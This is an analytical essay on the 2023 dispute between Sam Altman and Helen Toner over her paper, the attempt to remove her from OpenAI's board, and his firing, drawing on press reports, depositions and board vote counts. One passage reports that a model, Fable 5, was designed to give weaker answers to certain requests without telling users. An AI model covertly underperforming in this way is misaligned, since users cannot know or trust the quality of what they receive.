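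This was a clearer signal than the delay of 2022, because Anthropic announced it at the time and published its reasons at length. It is less clear what the company gave up. An article from TPI Media Group pointed out that awe at the model was good for business and made Anthropic more attractive to investors ahead of a rumoured stock market listing. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, accuses Anthropic of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release". He traces it back to 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write that announcement.

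If withholding a model brings in more business than it loses, a careless company will do it too, so outsiders learn nothing from it. Marcus's charge is hard to apply to the first Claude, because delaying its release brought Anthropic little publicity at the time. In that respect, the 2022 delay was better evidence of sincerity than the withholding of Mythos, but it was a weak signal because hardly anyone outside the company could see it.

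Delaying a release costs a company more now than it did in 2022, when there was barely a market for chatbots. Willison (2026) quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that a new model earns good margins only for the few months before competitors catch up, so that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window". A company that chooses to wait today therefore knows it is giving up more.

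But Anthropic does not always choose when to withhold a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone a day later. The government lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Anthropic lost sales during that time, but the loss is not evidence of its intentions, because the order came from the government.

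Outsiders also learn less from a company's decision to withhold a model as the practice becomes common. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) notes that leading companies increasingly restrict their most capable models, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind. Some restrictions hurt a company's credibility more than they help it. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was designed to give weaker answers to certain requests without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that users could not know when they were getting a weaker answer.

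## Altman's objection and Toner's reply

Altman objected that an OpenAI director had put her name to the comparison, and he thought this would hurt the company. He does not seem to have argued that the comparison was wrong. In the parts of his complaint that became public, he did not deny that Anthropic had held Claude back or that ChatGPT had made Google hurry.

Most of the public evidence about the exchange comes from two newspaper stories. The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023) appeared the week Altman returned. Its reporters had seen an email he wrote to colleagues about Toner. In December the Times published a longer reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

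### The conversation and the email

Altman spoke to Toner a few weeks before the board dismissed him on 17 November. CSET listed the paper in its newsletter of 26 October, so the conversation was probably in late October or early November. Neither story explains how Altman learned of the paper. In the first story he met Toner, and in the second he called her. A call is more likely, since she worked in Washington and he in San Francisco.

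According to the December story, Altman told Toner that the paper "could cause problems". She answered that it was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board. Altman accepted, and later emailed OpenAI's executives.

In the email, Altman complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's efforts to keep its technology safe while praising Anthropic's approach. He told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. He wrote that he did not feel he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this" and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

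Other outlets soon repeated the story, sometimes loosely. Al-Sibai wrote in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* that Altman reprimanded Toner in the email. By Altman's own account, he had already reprimanded her and sent the email to tell other people. Both that article and the Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* relied on the Times, so they add no independent evidence.

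"Reprimanded" is the newspaper's paraphrase. It would have been an odd word for Altman to use, because he had no authority to discipline Toner. Both sat on the six-member board, which could dismiss him.

The evidence for each part of the exchange varies in quality:

| What happened | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Altman thought he and Toner disagreed about the damage, and that a director's criticism carries weight | His own words in the email, which The New York Times quoted |
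| Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous | The same email, in the newspaper's paraphrase |
| Altman told Toner that the paper "could cause problems" | The December story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, with no source given for the remark |
| Toner offered an apology and Altman accepted it | The same December story, again with no source given |
| Toner told the board that she regretted her wording | Later press accounts that relied on unnamed people |

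The email is the only document in the table, and it gives Altman's side of the conversation, but he and Toner do not disagree much about what they said to each other. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the December story's account of Altman's later calls to other directors, in which he allegedly misreported a colleague's view of Toner. The story includes no objection to its account of his conversation with Toner.

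The email also shows that Altman had spoken to Toner before he wrote to his colleagues about her. In both stories, the discussions about removing her came after that email. He may have complained to someone at OpenAI before he called her, but nobody has reported that he did. On this evidence, he rightly took his complaint to Toner first.

Altman then emailed executives who worked under him to say he had reprimanded Toner, which is harder to defend. If the December story has the order right, she had already offered to apologise. Neither story lists the email's recipients, but if Brockman and Sutskever were among them, part of the board received Altman's version of the conversation in writing.

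### Why Anthropic was a sore point

Altman objected specifically to the paper's praise for Anthropic, which had become OpenAI's biggest rival and whose founders had left OpenAI on strained terms. Three people told The New York Times that in 2021 a senior scientist and other researchers asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and left to form Anthropic when that failed. Anthropic denies that its founders tried to oust him. If the three people are right, Toner had praised a company whose founders had once asked the board to remove Altman, as it did in November 2023.

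Altman had also objected to a director's dealings with Anthropic earlier that year. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts from the depositions in *Musk v. Altman*. In hers, Toner described a disagreement in spring 2023 over Poe, a product of D'Angelo's company Quora that gave users access to several companies' language models. She testified that Altman had told D'Angelo the only thing he disliked about Poe was that it used Anthropic's models. Toner said she learned this later, so her account is second-hand, but it fits the complaint he made to her in the autumn.

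In another document from the lawsuit, a February 2023 exchange with Musk, Altman wrote that Musk's attacks on OpenAI on Twitter hurt. He also conceded that OpenAI had got some things wrong and asked Musk what it should do differently. This suggests that Altman minded the publicity more than the criticism, although he also had reasons to be polite to an angry former backer.

Unlike Musk, Toner could criticise the ChatGPT launch to Altman directly or at a board meeting. But *Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her courtroom testimony that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, so she could not have warned the board about its effects beforehand. This makes it harder to argue that she ignored a private channel that worked, though it does not settle whether she should have written about the launch afterwards.

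### Toner's defence and her apology

Toner defended *Decoding Intentions* as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand what countries and companies intend to do with AI. This is a fair description, since the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic takes up only a small part of the paper.

Calling the paper "academic" is a less convincing defence if it means that the paper would have no practical effect, because CSET wants officials to use its work and Altman was worried about a government agency. A paper written to help officials decide which companies to trust was more of a threat to him than a journal article for scholars of signalling theory would have been. Toner could point out that she wrote for policymakers to show that she was not attacking OpenAI for its own sake, but this would hardly reassure Altman about regulators.

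According to press accounts from the following weeks, Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased things better, and that she had been writing for an academic audience and had not expected a wider one. In another account, she apologised for not anticipating how people might perceive the paper. Some executives told her that everything about OpenAI ends up in the press.

In all of these versions Toner apologised for her wording and for misjudging her audience, but she did not withdraw the comparison or agree that a director should not have published it. This probably explains why Altman could accept her apology and still write that they disagreed about the damage. He thought criticism from a director was harmful in itself, so better wording would have solved only part of the problem.

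In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the press had greatly overplayed the paper, and she put more weight on what Altman told other directors afterwards. Fortune (2024) summarised the same interview as saying that matters came to a head after the paper appeared. Both statements can be true, since the paper could have started the quarrel without being its main subject. Toner does have a reason to prefer her version, though, because if the paper was central, she voted to dismiss a chief executive who had just reprimanded her for it.

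The testimony from the lawsuit also covers the aftermath more than the conversation. Field and Lopatto (2026), in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, mentioned the "drama about Toner's paper" at the trial but reported only what Altman had allegedly told Sutskever about another director's opinion of Toner. In the extracts Heath published, a lawyer asked McCauley about the same allegation, not about any harm the paper had done.

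### What the Federal Trade Commission was investigating

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States and shares responsibility for competition law. Its inquiry into OpenAI became public in July 2023, when the press obtained a 20-page letter from the commission demanding documents and answers. The commission asked how OpenAI collected its training data, how it assessed risks before releasing a product, and what it did when its models made false statements about real people. It also asked about a fault in March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see other users' information.

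Journalists described the inquiry differently because the letter covered both the data OpenAI used to build its technology and a data breach. The New York Times wrote that the inquiry concerned the first, while Al-Sibai called it an investigation of the second.

The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can sue, or settle on terms that bind the company for many years. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures, as well as some of the pictures. A similar order could have required OpenAI to delete the models behind ChatGPT. That would have been extreme, and nobody has reported that the commission was considering it, but Altman had reason to be careful while the inquiry was open.

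### Whether a regulator could have used the paper

The paper would have given the commission almost nothing on the questions about data. The criticisms of OpenAI that it lists, such as those over copyright, were already public, and the commission could demand OpenAI's internal records.

The commission's investigators might have been more interested in the passage where the co-authors suggest why OpenAI tested ChatGPT less thoroughly than GPT-4, because the commission was asking how OpenAI assessed risks before a release. Since Toner was a director, the explanation might have looked like inside knowledge rather than a guess, and an investigator could reasonably have wanted to ask her what she knew. But the commission could have questioned OpenAI's directors even if none of them had written a paper.

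A lawyer might also have tried to present Toner's words as an admission by OpenAI, since American courts sometimes treat what a company's representative says about her work for it as the company's own statement. OpenAI would have had a good answer, because Toner wrote as an employee of Georgetown University, with two co-authors who had no connection to OpenAI's board.

OpenAI had published some similar material itself, since the GPT-4 system card included the forecasters' advice to delay. A regulator trying to show that OpenAI knew its releases could hurry competitors would have found better evidence there than in *Decoding Intentions*.

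Still, Altman was right that a director's criticism carries extra weight, at least with readers who know she is a director, whether or not the paper contained anything new. If a competitor had accused OpenAI of starting a race to the bottom, officials would have discounted it, because a competitor risks nothing by accusing a rival. Toner risked her standing with her colleagues, and perhaps her board seat. By the paper's own theory, that risk makes her criticism more believable.

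That is a reason to expect some harm, but "dangerous" was a strong word. The paper could have embarrassed OpenAI in front of the commission and encouraged the commission's staff to ask harder questions. It is hard to see how the paper could have changed the legal case, and nobody has reported that the commission raised it.

### Who had noticed the paper before 17 November

Very few people outside the field seem to have noticed the comparison before the board dismissed Altman. CSET had given the paper one line in a newsletter, without mentioning OpenAI. Accounts of the dispute cite no article, customer complaint or question from an official that the paper had prompted by then. Altman reportedly told Toner that it "could cause problems", which also suggests he was worried about what might happen. The word "damage" in his email is more ambiguous and may mean he thought some harm had already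 been done.

Five days after the dismissal, the essayist Gwern called the disputed passage "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" and argued that Altman's objection was a pretext for changing the balance of the board (quoted in Willison, 2023). "No one" is an exaggeration, since CSET's subscribers included the officials and researchers it wrote for, and OpenAI's staff had evidently found the paper. A small readership also doesn't show that Altman was insincere. If he feared that journalists would pick up the comparison, he had reason to complain before they did.

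The coverage that followed partly bore out this fear. Once journalists read the paper, they focused on the few sentences about ChatGPT and Claude, and some made them harsher. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* described the paper as criticising the AI hype that ChatGPT generated. The paper's phrase about hype comes in its passage on Anthropic, which wanted to avoid stoking it. Most of the coverage also left out the paper's kinder remarks about OpenAI's system card.

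But these journalists were covering the dismissal of the most famous chief executive in AI, and they would have looked closely at anything his fellow directors had published. Without the dismissal, the comparison might have gone largely unnoticed in the third case study of a paper mostly about governments. Instead, the paper reached a wide audience largely through the Times's report of Altman's email.

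## The discussions about removing Toner from the board

Altman accepted Toner's apology but also started discussions with colleagues about whether she should remain a director. Neither side disputes this, and Altman reportedly conceded that he handled it clumsily. The two sides disagree about what he told directors about each other's opinions. According to Toner and several reporters, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, although McCauley had never said so.

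Nobody has reported a vote on the matter, and Toner was still a director when the board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023.

### Altman's conversations with directors

The New York Times broke the story in the week of Altman's return. According to Futurism's account of that report, anonymous people familiar with the situation said Altman had raised the question of removing Toner. In December, Charles Duhigg added more in The New Yorker, citing a source familiar with the events. According to The Decoder's summary of his article, Altman spoke to directors one-on-one about replacing Toner, and when the directors later talked to each other, they realised he had wrongly described some of them as supporting her removal. Duhigg's source said Altman was trying to play them off against each other.

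Sounding out directors one at a time is not improper, and Altman's opponents did much the same to him. Sutskever testified that he sent a 52-page memo criticising Altman only to the independent directors, because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them. But directors who talk in pairs have to rely on each other for what absent colleagues think, so a false report can go unnoticed for some time.

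### Sutskever's support

In his deposition for *Musk v. Altman* on 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had talked with Altman about Toner's leaving the board, but said, "I don't remember the specifics." Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then asked whether he had supported removing Toner or asking her to leave. "At least at one point, I expressed support," he answered (transcript, pp. 303–304).

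Sutskever remembered that Toner's article praised Anthropic but did not remember what it criticised about OpenAI. He had thought the article close to inappropriate for a director. He did not say when he had expressed support for removing her, or whether he later changed his mind.

On those two pages, Eddy did not ask Sutskever whether Altman had told him anything about McCauley's opinion. Someone trying to find out why Sutskever had supported removing Toner would naturally have asked this next, but Eddy was OpenAI's lawyer and had little reason to, since the answer might have hurt her client. Sutskever's answers help Altman because they mean that a director who later voted to dismiss Altman had thought, at least for a time, that Toner should go.

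Sutskever's support for removing Toner is still puzzling, because he also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and Toner's vote would have been useful for that. He may have disliked the paper and not thought about the votes. He may also have agreed with Altman to avoid revealing his own plans, though he did not say this. If Altman did tell him that McCauley wanted Toner out, Sutskever may have assumed that the matter was nearly settled and gone along with it.

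The Wall Street Journal later reported that other executives were also discussing Toner about two days before Altman's dismissal, in a Slack channel that Sutskever could read. They reportedly wrote that the real problem was effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and that OpenAI needed to shed its associations with it. Toner's former employer, Open Philanthropy, was closely tied to the movement. If the report is right, some of Toner's critics were by then objecting to her background as well as her paper.

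### What Altman allegedly said about McCauley

The December 2023 New York Times story named McCauley as the director whose opinion Altman had misreported. Toner made the accusation in her own name in May 2024, saying in a podcast interview that after her paper came out Altman "started lying to other board members" to try to force her off the board, as quoted in TechYes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*.

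In March 2025 Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, published a more specific version. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #12*, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the October 2023 paper, but McCauley had not said this. Hagey's article was an excerpt from her forthcoming book about Altman, so the article and the book are a single account. She based it on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai (2025), in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

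Toner repeated the accusation under oath in a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. She said Altman had told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, and that this director said she had never suggested it. Field and Lopatto (2026), who reported the testimony from the courtroom, did not name the director, but McCauley was the only other woman on the board.

| Account | Who heard Altman's claim | What he allegedly claimed | Where the account comes from |
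| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duhigg, December 2023 | Directors, in separate conversations | That some of their colleagues supported removing Toner | A source familiar with the events |
| The New York Times, December 2023 | Other directors | That McCauley wanted Toner removed | Interviews with more than 25 people |
| Toner's podcast interview, May 2024 | Other directors | Unspecified lies intended to force her out | Toner, not under oath |
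| Hagey, March 2025 | Sutskever | That McCauley had said Toner should leave because of the article | Dozens of interviews with insiders |
| Toner's testimony, played in May 2026 | Sutskever | That another director had suggested Toner resign | Toner, under oath |

These accounts fit together well, but they may all come from the same few people. The board had only six members, and the four who dismissed Altman had the most reason to describe his conduct to reporters. The accounts differ on whether Altman misrepresented McCauley's opinion once, to Sutskever, or the opinions of several directors to several others. Duhigg reports the second, which is more damaging because a single misrepresentation is easier to explain as a mistake.

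The exact wording also matters, because a director who thinks a colleague "should leave" may hope she will resign quietly, while one who wants her "removed" may be ready to vote her out. Nobody has published a message or note in which Altman attributes either view to McCauley.

Toner did not hear the conversation. Sutskever is the witness to what Altman told him, and McCauley to what she had or had not said. Field and Lopatto reported that jurors heard McCauley say in her deposition that Altman's "pattern of lying" had led others at OpenAI to copy him. That accusation is serious, but much more general than the claim that he misreported her opinion of Toner.

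Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Hagey for her article, so she must have learned what Altman told him from somebody else. Eddy read him two other sentences from the article. Sutskever confirmed the first, which said he had been waiting for a moment when the board might replace Altman. He corrected the second, which said he had expected employees to cheer at the dismissal. He had only expected them not to feel strongly about it. Hagey did fairly well for a reporter who had not talked to him, which is some reason to trust her on McCauley as well.

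### Altman's answers

Altman's first known answer was in Duhigg's article. He allegedly called his own approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative, and considered the discussions a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate". He also thought that some directors lacked experience and were intimidated by their responsibilities. He thus conceded that he had handled the matter badly, but not that he had said anything false. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed The New York Times's December story.

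Altman testified in court on 12 May 2026. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, said Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked whether he agreed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. KVIA quoted him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

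None of these answers directly addresses whether Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. Altman could truthfully say he had not tried to deceive anyone if he had misunderstood McCauley, or if he had never mentioned her.

The directors did not ask Altman about the allegation in November 2023, when memories were fresh. Toner acknowledged in her deposition that the board gave neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to tell his side before it acted. This was a serious omission if the allegation was one of the reasons for distrusting Altman, because a call between him, Sutskever and McCauley might have cleared it up. Sutskever later testified that the process was rushed and that the board was inexperienced in board matters, which is close to Altman's complaint.

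### Whether it could have been a misunderstanding

If McCauley had told Altman that the paper put the board in an awkward position, he might have taken this to mean that she wanted Toner to go and told Sutskever that this was her opinion. Sutskever could also have mistaken Altman's guess about McCauley's view for a report of what she had said. Either mistake is easy to make in a private conversation about a colleague.

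Two similar allegations make an innocent mistake less likely. In April 2026, The New Yorker published a profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on notes in which Dario Amodei described an encounter from before he left OpenAI, and thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Altman told Dario and Daniela Amodei that he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied having said anything. According to a person briefed on the exchange, Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman told the magazine that he remembered it differently and had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

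The other allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman allegedly told Murati that the legal department had said the model did not need a review by the company's safety board. According to Hagey, the company's head lawyer said he had given no such advice.

In all three cases, Altman allegedly supported his position by attributing a claim to an absent colleague, who then denied making it. But the accusers are not neutral. Amodei runs OpenAI's biggest rival, and Sutskever testified that he got the story about GPT-4 Turbo from Murati and never checked it with the lawyer. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) notes that Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events in the New Yorker profile. People who have stopped trusting a colleague may also be quicker to interpret a mix-up as a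 lie.

It would also have been a risky lie, since Sutskever could have exposed it by calling McCauley. Altman may have thought such a call unlikely, though. Sutskever testified that he did not often interact with McCauley or Toner in 2023.

Altman probably gave Sutskever a false account of McCauley's opinion. Toner has said so under oath, Hagey reported it based on other sources, and Altman has answered only in general terms. The evidence that he knew it was false is weaker, and rests mainly on the similar stories and the fact that he had something to gain.

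### The votes needed to remove Toner

Altman's potential gain from removing Toner depends on how the board made decisions. The counts below are based on the assumption that each director had one vote and that a decision needed a majority of the directors in office. A charity's bylaws can set different rules, but these are consistent with what happened in November, when four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive.

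Removing Toner would then have taken four votes. Altman could probably have counted on Brockman, who resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal. With Sutskever's support he would have had three votes, and he would still have needed D'Angelo or McCauley, since Toner was very unlikely to vote for her own removal.

McCauley would therefore have had the deciding vote. If Sutskever believed that she wanted Toner out, he would have believed that a majority did. Altman would not then have needed a formal vote, because a director who learns that four colleagues want her to leave may well resign. A false report of McCauley's opinion could have helped to create a real majority for removing Toner.

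If directors could not vote on their own removal and only the votes cast counted, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have removed Toner by three votes to two. Altman would not have needed McCauley's vote, though her supposed opinion might still have helped to persuade Sutskever.

### Dismissing Altman without Toner

Four of the six directors, the smallest possible majority, dismissed Altman. Removing Toner first would have protected him only if an ally had taken her place, because the other three would otherwise have been a majority of the remaining five.

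| Toner's seat | Directors | Votes needed | Likely votes to dismiss Altman | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toner keeps it | 6 | 4 | 4 (Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo, Sutskever) | Altman goes |
| Empty | 5 | 3 | 3 (McCauley, D'Angelo, Sutskever) | Altman goes |
| An ally of Altman has it | 6 | 4 | 3 (McCauley, D'Angelo, Sutskever) | Altman stays |

If Toner's seat had been left empty, dismissing Altman would have taken three votes instead of four, so his other three opponents could have removed him without her. This assumes they would still have wanted to, and McCauley and D'Angelo might have been more cautious after losing Toner.

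In the comment that Willison quoted, Gwern also wrote that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint her replacement. The new director would then have helped him appoint others until he had a permanent majority on the board, the only body that could dismiss him.

Gwern assumed that Sutskever would vote with Altman. On a board of five, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have appointed an ally by three votes to two. With the ally's vote, they could then have appointed a second ally. Altman, Brockman and the two allies would have had four of the seven votes, so Altman would no longer have needed Sutskever's.

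But if Sutskever had voted with D'Angelo and McCauley on the board of five, the three would have had the majority instead and could have filled Toner's seat with their own choice. They could also have dismissed Altman immediately. Removing Toner would therefore have been dangerous for Altman if he had misjudged Sutskever, and it turned out that he had.

Altman had a motive to remove Toner that had nothing to do with her paper, but this does not prove that he acted on it. Removing her would have given him the same advantage even if he honestly thought she had harmed the company. Duhigg reported that Altman talked about replacing Toner, not just removing her, but any chief executive who wanted a director to leave would have to think about a successor, and three other seats were already empty.

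### The deadlock over new directors

Altman could have avoided this situation by filling the three empty board seats earlier in the year. thezvi argues that five of the nine directors were loyal to Altman at the start of 2023, not counting Sutskever, and calls it an "epic level of incompetence" to let three of them leave without replacing them.

The five would be Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, but that count is generous. Zilis testified at the trial that the first concern she raised internally about Altman was ChatGPT's release without any notice to the board (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was also close to Musk, although she sent Altman a message of support after his dismissal. If Altman had asked Hoffman to leave, as Semafor's sources said, he gave up one of those votes himself.

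The next table shows how the balance shifted as directors left. It counts the three who left as Altman's allies, which may be wrong for Zilis. Sutskever appears in both of the last two columns because either side could have hoped for his vote.

| Month in 2023 | Directors | Majority | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and any of the three still on the board | The four who later dismissed Altman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
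| January | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| April | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| October | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In April Altman could still have appointed a new director if Sutskever and Hurd had voted with him. After Hurd left in the summer, he also needed a vote from one of the independent directors. The independent directors could not appoint anyone without Sutskever or one of Altman's supporters. The directors knew that a new member would break the tie for one side or the other. Gwern thought this was why they had been unable to agree on candidates "all this time".

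The deadlock over the empty seats had little to do with the paper, which appeared months after they fell vacant. But the deadlock made every remaining director's vote more important, including Toner's. Her vote would rarely have been decisive on a board of nine, but with only six directors, her departure could have ended the deadlock in Altman's favour.

Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and that removing Altman was not feasible before then. He said a series of rapid departures brought this about. The table only partly supports his account. In January the four who later dismissed Altman would have been one vote short of a majority, but after Hoffman and Zilis left in March they would already have had four votes of seven. Hurd's exit only widened that margin. Sutskever could not remember exactly who had left,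 and he may not have known by the spring how the three independent directors would vote.

Loeber's guess that one more director would have made the dismissal less likely also has less support from the vote count than it seems to. If Hurd alone had stayed and sided with Altman, Altman would still have lost by four votes to three. But the four directors who removed him would have had to persuade one more person or hide their plans from him.

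Sutskever had another way to remove Altman, at least in theory. Farrow and Marantz reported that when Altman became chief executive, he agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both thought it necessary. All three men confirmed the pact. Brockman called it informal and said that Altman had proposed it. The pact was no use to Sutskever in 2023 because it required Brockman's agreement, and Sutskever had written a critical memo about Brockman as well.

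Altman's return ended the deadlock. He testified that he agreed to come back only if the old board left and the new one was "stable" and "would work with me". Only D'Angelo kept his seat, so none of the three employees who had been on the board in October had a vote when new directors joined.

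## How much the dispute contributed to Altman's firing

The board dismissed Altman about three weeks after CSET listed the paper in its newsletter, so it was natural to connect the two events. Toner may have voted against Altman because he had reprimanded her and then tried to remove her from the board. That attempt may also have convinced other directors that he lied to them. Or the directors may already have had enough complaints to dismiss him, and the dispute added another.

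The four directors who dismissed Altman may have had different reasons. The same episode could have angered Toner and alarmed McCauley even if Sutskever learned nothing new from it.

### What the directors wrote on 17 November

In OpenAI's announcement, the directors wrote that they had decided to fire Altman after a "deliberative review process". They accused him of a lack of candour that made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no example and did not mention the paper, safety or any product.

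A director could have signed the board's statement that Altman lacked candour because they believed he had misreported a colleague's opinion, or because they resented learning about ChatGPT from Twitter. The charge poorly describes the quarrel over the paper itself, since Altman had told both Toner and his executives what he thought of the paper.

The directors gave no example, so outsiders looked for one. Within a week, the Times's story about Altman's email told them of a dispute over Toner's paper that could explain the firing. That probably accounts for much of the attention the paper received, and it supports Toner's complaint that the press overplayed it. But Toner's first explanation was nearly as general as the board's. She told The Wall Street Journal in December that the aim of the firing had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023).

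### A quarrel between Altman and Toner

The vote count is the best argument that a personal quarrel caused the dismissal. If the decision needed a majority of all six directors, Altman would have kept his job had Toner abstained, so her motive could have decided the outcome, whatever the other three who voted to fire him thought. Altman had just reprimanded her and, by her own account, she had discovered that he was lying to get rid of her.

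Toner's conduct after the dismissal gave critics further grounds for complaint. Sutskever said in his deposition that, on the weekend after the dismissal, she told the directors about a proposal for Anthropic, the company her paper had praised, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive of the proposal than he was, and Toner the most supportive of all. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) quotes him as telling the court that he was "not excited" about a merger.

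That is awkward for her, but it is stronger evidence of her opinion of Anthropic, which the paper had already made public, than of a grudge against Altman. OpenAI had also just lost its chief executive and its president, and a merger may have looked like a way to steady the company. The talks ended almost immediately, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Sutskever's position is the strongest evidence against the idea that Altman was fired in a quarrel over the paper. Sutskever called the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and at one point supported removing Toner, yet he wrote the memo that made the case for dismissing Altman. If the directors had been taking sides over the paper, he would have sided with Altman.

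### The attempt to remove Toner as proof of dishonesty

The blogger thezvi argues that Altman's alleged misrepresentation of McCauley's opinion was reason enough to fire him. In his view, a board must fire a chief executive who lies to directors about one another to gain control of the board, whatever else he has done.

The episode may also have carried special weight because the directors could have checked it more easily than most of the executives' complaints. Sutskever got most of his evidence from Murati and testified that he had not checked it with the other people involved. But if Altman told him that McCauley wanted Toner gone, Sutskever had heard the claim himself, and McCauley knew what she had said. The two could have compared accounts in a single conversation, without alerting anyone who worked for Altman.

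In a podcast interview that Marcus quotes in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, Toner said the episode "really damaged our ability to trust" Altman. But she introduced it as "another example", after complaints about ChatGPT, Altman's ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and what he told the board about safety procedures.

The directors may also have judged Altman's conduct less harshly at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported that those who compared notes concluded he had left one of them with a misleading perception of a colleague's view. That is a milder charge than lying, though the newspaper may have softened the wording.

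D'Angelo's later conduct also counts against the idea that this one episode disqualified Altman. He voted to fire Altman in November 2023, but in March 2024 he was one of the directors who, according to OpenAI, "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. He may have decided that the company could not keep its staff without Altman. Even so, he would have found it hard to endorse Altman if he thought Altman had told a lie that no board could forgive.

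### A longer pattern

The directors who have testified describe an accumulation of complaints. Toner gave the clearest statement in a deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, saying that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She traced the decision to Sutskever confiding his own concerns about Altman, not to anything that had happened to her.

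McCauley also testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries raised by senior leaders at OpenAI. She described "repeated crisis events" arising from Altman's behaviour. She also thought the board was losing control of the company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. These concerns do not include any harm the paper might have done to OpenAI.

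Sutskever's testimony is the most useful evidence here, because he disliked the paper and had no reason to protect Toner. In court on 11 May 2026 he again said he had thought of removing Altman at least a year before the vote, and so about eleven months before the paper. According to Reuters, he had also discussed the idea with Murati "for a long time". The sections of his memo that OpenAI's lawyer took him through in the deposition were about Altman's treatment of executives, and none were about Toner.

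A pattern is harder to check than a single event. Toner conceded in the podcast interview that Altman could always find an innocent explanation for each incident. Fortune quoted her as saying that all four directors nevertheless decided that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Readers who know of only a few incidents, each with a possible excuse, have to trust the directors about the rest. The directors also have an interest in being believed, since a considered judgement about a pattern makes them look better than a reaction to one quarrel.

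However, some of the support comes from people who did not vote on the dismissal. According to Toner's account in Gizmodo, two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman. Field and Lopatto reported from the courtroom that Murati testified that Altman had undermined her. She had wanted him back after the dismissal and had criticised how the board handled it, so she cannot have been defending the board's decision out of loyalty.

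Al-Sibai wrote that Hagey attributed Altman's firing to power struggles, while thezvi took her article as proof that ordinary misconduct by a chief executive was the cause. The attempt to remove Toner fits both explanations because it was a move for control of the board and allegedly involved a lie.

### WilmerHale's review

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Taylor and Summers chaired the committee. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings but not the report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

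- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal;
- the statement of 17 November accurately described the board's decision and its reasons;
- the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company told investors, customers or business partners;
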